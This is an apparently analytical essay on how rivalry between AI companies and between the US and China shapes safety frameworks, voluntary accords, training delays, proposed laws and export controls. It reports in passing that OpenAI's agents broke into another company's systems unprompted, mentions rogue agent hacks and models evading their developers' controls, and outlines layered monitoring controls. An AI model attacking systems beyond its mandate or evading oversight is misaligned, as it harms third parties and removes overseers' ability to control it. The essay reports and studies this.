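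This reasoning becomes a problem when many companies follow it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first release without safeguards raises the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by 5 percentage points, and that each later release raises it by only 1 point because attackers already have most of what they need. If nine more companies release models without safeguards, each can correctly say that it adds little risk, but together they add 9 points, nearly twice as much as the first.

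The argument also depends on the models being equally capable, because a rival's careless release of a weaker model would not justify doing the same with a stronger one. Google asks whether a rival's model has reached the same threshold, but two models above that threshold may still differ widely in capability. GLM-5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's tests and fell far behind it on another.

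The thresholds offer some protection against a gradual decline in standards. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to what the tools available in 2021 could provide, and Google's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI as their baseline. A model that crosses a threshold therefore still counts as dangerous even if rivals have released similar ones. A company that cites a rival's lax standards still has to admit, at least internally, that its own model is dangerous, and then explain why it is releasing it anyway.

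### What competition can explain

Anthropic's written reasons are direct evidence that competition changed a promise. It describes safety as a collective action problem, meaning that safety depends on what several developers do together, and it states in its conditional commitments when it would behave differently. But Anthropic also writes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected pressure, before any rival had forced it to choose. A company that doubts all its rivals will be careful also risks little by promising to delay if they are.

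When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) cited both competition and what it had learned from more than two years of the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Some earlier changes had little to do with rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, or until a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. The explanation is reasonable, though six months is a long time for a company that releases new models every few months.

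The 2026 policy also tightened some things by introducing risk reports that weigh dangers against benefits. Outside reviewers check some of these reports, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review. Google's April 2026 revision added lower thresholds that trigger some precautions earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still thinks Anthropic's policy is a bad trade, because the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He concludes that it has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". That seems too strong for biological weapons, where specific protections remain, but about right for automated AI research when a careless rival is close.

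Evidence about shorter testing is thinner. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since releasing GPT-4. Automated tests may explain part of this, since OpenAI's framework says that more frequent releases need tests that can keep up. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A New York Times report in September described OpenAI executives dismissing internal safety warnings. These accounts fit the theory that competition weakens safety, but a badly run company without rivals might do the same.

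*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power required. If a whole training run needed that monitoring, a job of 100 days would take 120 on the same chips. A delay of almost three weeks matters when rivals are about three months apart. OpenAI accepted the overhead anyway after its own agents broke into another company's systems, which suggests that companies will use extra computing power for safety when the danger has become embarrassing.

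### OpenAI's promise meets a dangerous model

OpenAI's promise to halt development got its first real test in the same weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. By 1 September the company was sure that it had. *Path to Astra* called Astra the first OpenAI model at that level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

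OpenAI's 2025 framework had left the Critical standard blank, so the company set out the required safeguards when the model that had to meet them already existed and rivals were close. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The agents' break-in happened around the same time, so the pause can't be attributed to the framework alone.

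The episode doesn't fit a pure prisoner's dilemma, because OpenAI held back although nobody had promised to wait for it. But OpenAI also set the conditions for resuming, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the new standard was as strict as the one it would have written under less pressure.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the six largest American names in AI made a promise together. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

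1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and should prevent it from breaking into systems its developer did not intend.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

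This could make it harder for a company to abandon a precaution quietly. An executive who wanted to skip a test would have to get past an internal checker, an outside auditor and a group of directors. The arrangement also partly addresses Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, since its main American rivals signed the same text.

The accord is much vaguer about how strict the controls should be. An auditor can confirm that a company's filter works as intended, even if the company intended it to be weak. Two signatories could therefore pass their audits with very different levels of safety, and the less safe one could release sooner. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

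A company also faces no legal penalty for ignoring the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text leaves room for later laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Developers outside the group, including Amazon and all the Chinese companies, made no promises.

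The White House has since said, on 3 December, that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards matter more than the hiring because they could set a level of safety that every signatory must meet. A company that misses either deadline would risk bad publicity and annoying the president. That may be enough to keep companies on schedule while the public is paying attention, but the pressure would be weakest on a company that could gain a large lead by missing a deadline.

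### Pacing, and a delay of six weeks

Some employees of AI companies want to slow the race. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They may have appealed to the government because they thought their own employers could not slow down much alone.

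In September, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposes that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting evaluators. The other proposals required action by other companies or governments, partly because some kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.

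Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system might behave. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real models, so they could make use of extra time. Amodei argues that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. No incident had prompted this delay, which was mainly meant to protect the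 model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves its filters against misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate the resulting postponement of dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

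The six-week delay is forecast to postpone Anthropic's model by only three days because the company delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the run should start from a better position. A similar delay at every company might therefore add little time before dangerous AI appears. But the forecast measures only the postponement, and the delay could still be useful if Anthropic spends it on security and alignment, because a model that arrives three days later with much better security is safer than one that arrives on time without it.

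If the forecast is right, it also weakens Amodei's point about sacrifice. A delay that sets Anthropic back only days in its progress towards the most advanced systems may not reduce its technical lead much. The company could still lose customers, who buy the models available now, and it had listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to take pressure from investors seriously. Basu reports that in September he postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

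Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make its successors more capable. Lifland's group expects this to slow progress more than the single delay. If Anthropic keeps up the practice while AI takes over more and more AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The effect is larger than that of the single delay because the wait applies to each new model and keeps the best one out of research while it lasts.

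All these numbers come from a model of how AI might speed up its own development. Nobody can check the model yet, and Lifland stresses that its estimates are very uncertain. Still, even the longest of these delays is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement.

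### Anthropic's "race to the top"

In Amodei's "race to the top", competition for recruits is only one of the ways a successful company pushes its rivals to improve their safety practices. When Anthropic adopts a precaution and still wins customers, its rivals can no longer plausibly say that they can't afford to do the same. When it publishes a safety technique, they can copy it without paying to invent it. Customers and journalists may also ask the rivals why they lag behind. Amodei believes these effects are strong but easy to overlook, because they happen without any central plan, and that they work to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead.

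In the two-company game, a company that races against a careful rival may lose good engineers and nervous customers, which lowers the reward for racing alone. If it loses enough of them, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. This change would not require any company to sacrifice itself for the others or any government to act.

Some of the record supports this. Safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve in about two years. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track were shaped in part by Meta's framework. In the clearest recent case, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and on 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire,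 METR and Transluce.

Each of these could have another explanation. METR had proposed safety frameworks to the whole industry, so they might have spread without Anthropic. Between Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's pilot, OpenAI signed an accord that calls for outside evaluators and was being heavily criticized for what its agents had done. Two months is quick for a company to copy a rival, and responding to the White House might take about as long.

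Companies can copy weaker promises as well. OpenAI published its rival clause in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped some of its unilateral commitments ten months later. Nothing shows that Anthropic followed OpenAI's example. Its stated reason was that the least careful developers would set the pace, which is the opposite of what the race to the top predicts. Anthropic seems to believe both, since it wrote its policy expecting a lone pause to fail, while its chief executive expects other companies to follow a good example.

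The two beliefs can be reconciled if the outcome depends on how much a precaution hurts a company's competitive position. Publishing a report or admitting a few evaluators barely reduces a company's lead, and it may help with recruiting. Holding back a finished model for months gives rivals time to take the company's customers, and better recruiting won't make up for that. Anthropic's promise to match a better precaution applies only when the cost is comparable, and it doesn't require a delay. On this reading, the race to the top spreads the precautions that do little competitive harm, while the more harmful ones are adopted only by companies frightened enough to accept the disadvantage.

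Anthropic's latest delay tests that reading, but rivals have had less than a week to respond. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all expressed general support for the September call for a slowdown. But OpenAI is not relying on example alone to bring one about. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that pacing would take collective action among the companies and government measures that change their incentives.

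## How company rivalry shapes national law

Most of OpenAI's rivals also asked for regulation in 2026. By July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. A company can more easily accept a costly precaution if its competitors must accept it too. But the companies that would have to obey these laws are also helping to write them, and each has reason to want others to bear the cost.

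### How rivalry gets into a statute

Companies often ask for rules that would burden their competitors more than themselves, and the clearest examples concern China. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for stronger controls on chip exports. It also calls for federal agencies to ban frontier systems from their computers unless the systems have undergone a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI already lets CAISI examine its models, so the ban would affect it little. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. There are real security reasons for these measures, but Chinese developers would bear most of the burden.

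Companies also warn that they, or their engineers, will leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, and within days said it had no plans to leave. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols, incident reports and outside audits for frontier models. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to the sponsor that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* recounts how the company lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did.

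The warning may not be why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He publicly objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by the danger of their uses. Still, the weaker law he signed in 2025, SB 53, does not require outside audits. OpenAI has since proposed audits and incident reports much like those in SB 1047, which it had opposed. Tech Policy Press allows for a sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI objected mainly to a state making the rules.

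The third argument is that foreign competitors will catch up. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, as quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). A month is about a third of the American lead on Raschka's measure, but a month's delay would probably shrink that lead by much less, because companies continue their research while they hold back a finished model.

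### What five companies asked for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five large developers. Microsoft's main statement dates from 2023 and the other four from 2026.

| Company | Before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government may block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent evaluators, with a system for assigning them |
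| OpenAI | CAISI must test the most capable models but cannot block them | Annual audit by a third party |
| Google | The developer attests that it has followed its own safety framework | Annual audit, at first of procedures only |
| Microsoft | Government licenses the model, and the data centres used for training | Testing as part of the licence |
| Meta | No review that delays release; government sees partly trained models | None mentioned |

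Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg instead wants companies to share models with the government during training, so that government engineers can find and repair security holes before the public gets access. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* explains that this was meant to strengthen infrastructure without slowing releases. That could work against hacking, because defenders can patch flaws, but there is no comparable patch for a model that helps someone make a biological virus.

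The companies disagree most about who can stop a release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such a requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools. For example, if five developers each released a model every two months and CAISI could test one a month, 18 of the year's 30 models would be released untested. OpenAI would address this by starting the requirement only once CAISI has the capacity, which could take a while.

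Google would leave still more to the industry. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. At first, auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. The company could respond to problems before the audit report became final, and the report would stay confidential. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary". But the FARO could become stricter. Google's models for it include the body that regulates American stockbrokers, which writes binding rules that the government can veto, and Google expects audits to assess safety itself once standards exist.

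The plans also differ in whom they cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, and later replace it with a test of what a model can do. Google argues that counting operations catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

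OpenAI wants Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then preempt, or override, state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. A weak federal law with broad preemption could remove stronger state rules and leave little in their place.

### Amodei's five principles and a leaked bill

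On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block releases, training and internal use.
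3. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One way would be a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Covering internal use prevents a company from avoiding a release test by keeping its best model for its own research, which is where the speed limit is supposed to apply. Amodei argues for compulsion because a single company's defection can put the public at risk even if all the others behave safely. He also wants the power to block to follow a defined procedure, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

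In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports Amodei's call for federal law to mainly set a minimum standard that states can add to. Amodei also says companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every regulation.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been pitching a narrower draft bill to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72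 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

The casualty figure is low compared with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle, because a model that makes a biological weapon much easier to build may be dangerous for years before anyone tries to use it, and officials would struggle to show that an attack was close. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was, and that business interests had won out over safety. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's November principles, which include a broader power to block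 and more freedom for the states, may be partly a result of that backlash.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest companies, shapes regulation to its own advantage. Trump's adviser David Sacks used the term to describe Amodei's November plan. In an October post, Sacks had written that some ideas in Anthropic's draft might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

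Smaller developers have made the charge too. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, the Canadian company's chief executive, agrees that AI needs guardrails but calls the leading companies a cartel. He recalls that in 1975 the American securities regulator recognised three firms as reliable raters of bonds, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The sellers of the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez also cites the waiver from competition law that carmakers sought in Europe in the 1980s, arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and repair.

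The bond example is uncomfortably close to Anthropic's draft, which let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. A rating firm's fee did not formally depend on its rating either, but a firm that gave low ratings could lose the next contract. Anthropic's published framework partly addresses this problem. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that a company can't shop for a lenient one.

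Anthropic can answer the point about start-ups more easily. The rules would apply only to companies that pass its thresholds for both money and computing power, which leaves out nearly all young companies. The problem is greater for medium-sized companies. If tests, audits and reports cost $25 million a year, that would be 5 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A law could reduce large companies' advantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue, or by having a public agency do the testing.

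People who want more regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Their concern is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree to slow down together could also agree on prices. This is a reason for officials to supervise the talks, but it doesn't show that the safety problem is invented.

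Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Liability gives incumbents no role in writing rules, and it rewards any precaution that works, including ones no regulator has thought of. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, which seems right for dangers of that size.

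### The United States: strong interventions, thin statutes

American states have gone further than Congress in passing laws on frontier AI. According to OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, California requires disclosure of safety practices, New York adopted a similar approach, and Illinois added independent verification. The Trump administration tried to halt state-by-state regulation with an executive order in December 2025, but its plan for federal preemption was still incomplete the following May, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

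The US federal government has restricted releases of AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare described the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

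These interventions suggest that competition doesn't always produce weak control. Anthropic lost 19 days on the market under an administration that usually warns against slowing American AI. But a company can't plan for interventions it can't predict, and its competitors can't be sure that the same standard will apply to them. Export-control law also has no threshold like the 50 casualties in Anthropic's draft, which helps explain Hashim's complaint that the bill could make dangerous models harder to stop.

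Opponents blocked a bill for mandatory review on 29 September, the day the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. In November, Representative Lori Trahan published an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal standards and treat self-improving AI as a new category of catastrophic risk. California unveiled proposals the same month for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Both efforts appear in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

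Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said Trump would probably veto any regulation and Congress was unlikely to have the votes to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

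### The European Union: a delay that mostly spared frontier developers

The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, protect it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine developers that break these rules.

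The EU delayed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, that were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

Competitiveness arguments contributed to the EU's delay of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause so that regulation would not hold Europe back. The Commission refused at first. Four months later it proposed the delay, citing unfinished technical standards as well as the burden on business. The companies had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but those started on time. The delay therefore helped businesses that use AI more than it helped frontier developers.

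A voluntary Code of Practice gives model developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Some of the Act's duties remain unclear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident suits finished AI systems better than the models inside them. A literal reading could defeat the purpose of the reports, so the institute argues for a broader one.

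Europe is also about to try part of what Sacks recommends. Under strict product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026, a person harmed by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless.

### China: control before launch, and a campaign against price wars

Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China already has extensive rules on AI risks, so global governance need not begin with US and allied rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure its output follows state content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

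China's rules on generative AI are binding, but they deal mainly with information and social order, and they do not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Regulators added that exemption, and softened a requirement that training data be accurate, between the draft of April 2023 and the final version that July. Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, which probably made the regulators more lenient.

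China also has laws against disorderly competition in the economic sense. Its Price Law forbids selling below cost to drive out rivals, and since October 2025 a revised competition law has barred online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. Chinese AI companies had a price war in May 2024, when Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 percent and Baidu made two models free. Even if these laws ended such price wars, they wouldn't require developers to put the money saved into testing. It is also unclear how a ban on selling below cost would apply to a model whose weights are free to download.

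### Which duties could become common rules

| Duty | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | State laws, for frontier models | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, for some public services, mainly about content |
| Report serious incidents | State laws | Yes | Yes, for cybersecurity incidents in general |
| Label AI-generated content | Some state law | Yes, in the AI Act | Yes |
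| Government check before release | Voluntary on paper, with some forced withdrawals | No prior approval | Yes, for some public services |

Incident reporting is the best candidate for a common rule. All three jurisdictions already require some of it, and reporting an incident afterwards doesn't delay a release. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, since a Chinese report on a network breach may not mention that an AI agent caused it. Labelling could be even easier to agree on, and Google has asked Congress to require watermarks. But labels would do little against the gravest risks.

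Countries' risk assessments are more alike in form than in content. American and European assessments both cover help with weapons, dangerous hacking and loss of control, so one set of tests might satisfy both. Google hopes other governments would automatically accept models that its proposed FARO has verified. That would save developers from repeating tests, but it would also give an American body funded by the industry great influence over safety standards abroad, which is close to what Gomez fears. China could add tests for the same dangers without giving up its content rules, but the United States could hardly adopt those rules because its constitution protects speech.

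The United States, the EU and China have no common version of the measures that would slow a developer most. American officials can stop a release without an agreed standard, the EU does not require approval in advance, and China's checks before launch are mainly about content. None of the three limits how quickly a company may use one model to build the next. If Congress alone adopted the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests, American developers would be delayed while the Chinese developer Moonshot could carry on.

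## How rivalry between states blocks shared rules

A waiting period that bound Moonshot as well as its American competitors would need China's consent. Such an agreement is hard to reach because each government fears that the other would gain more from it and suspects that the other would secretly break it. Neither wants foreigners inspecting its companies and laboratories, and the two disagree about which international body should make the rules. Rivalry between companies makes all these problems worse, but they would remain without it.

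### Who would gain more

A state that cares about relative gains asks whether a deal would improve its position compared with its rival's, as well as whether it would be better off than before. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V).

Suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times any extra gain its partner gets, where k is how much the state minds the gap. If a joint slowdown is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, because China also gets time to catch up, the United States values the deal at 3 − 2k and refuses it if k is above 1.5. If both sides got 4, each would value the deal at 4 whatever its k. Concern for relative gains can therefore block lopsided deals but not balanced ones.

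The United States and China each expect a deal on AI to favour the other. On 26 September 2026, the day after Xi's state visit to Washington ended, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He explained that a leader does not open up its technology to a rival (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Chinese scholars worry about the opposite. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages (quoted in Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

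The design of a treaty limiting computing power could determine which country it favors. A treaty that froze each country's computing power at its present level would preserve the American lead. A single cap for both countries would limit the United States first and let China catch up. Each government would probably accept the design that favors it and reject the other.

Protection against losing control of AI would benefit the two countries more evenly. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods are harder to share, because a method that makes a model follow instructions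 more reliably also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon, whereas a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful.

Companies encourage governments to think about the gap with China. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he said democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes competition with Chinese firms as a main reason American executives give for carrying on despite their own warnings. Altman, by contrast, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some of the talk of a race is self-serving, since the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind it.

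Governments would still care about gaining more than their rivals even if no companies were competing for customers. The United States and the Soviet Union had a nuclear arms race without such commercial competition. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, says that each power hopes AI will bring a strategic advantage its rival cannot match. State laboratories could pursue that advantage as eagerly as private ones.

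### Export controls on both sides

Export controls let a government slow its rival without the rival's agreement. They reduce US chip sales somewhat, but they harm Chinese developers more, which makes the controls attractive to anyone who cares about relative gains.

Chinese developers had partly avoided the American chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A new rule closes much of this route by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The rule took effect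 on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chips and export controls were still in dispute after the meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Many of the best Chinese models are already free to download, so the draft would do more to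 keep future techniques and unreleased models in China.

These controls could help or hinder an agreement. A longer lead makes a pause less risky for the United States, and Washington could offer to relax its controls in return for Chinese restraint. But Qing (2026) argues in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that repeated rounds of unilateral controls have eroded trust between the major powers. Writing in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qing blames this distrust for the lack of progress on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

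The offer of relaxed controls would be more persuasive if American policy were steadier. Washington had allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. But Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not being shipped in September. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that an American promise of chips would lead to deliveries.

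OpenAI and Anthropic lobby for tighter chip export controls, which would hold back their Chinese competitors, while Nvidia lobbies to sell chips to those competitors. Chinese chip makers benefit when Nvidia can't make those sales. Even if all these companies stopped lobbying, the military case for the controls would remain, because advanced chips can train models that help with weapons and hacking.

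### Fear of secret cheating

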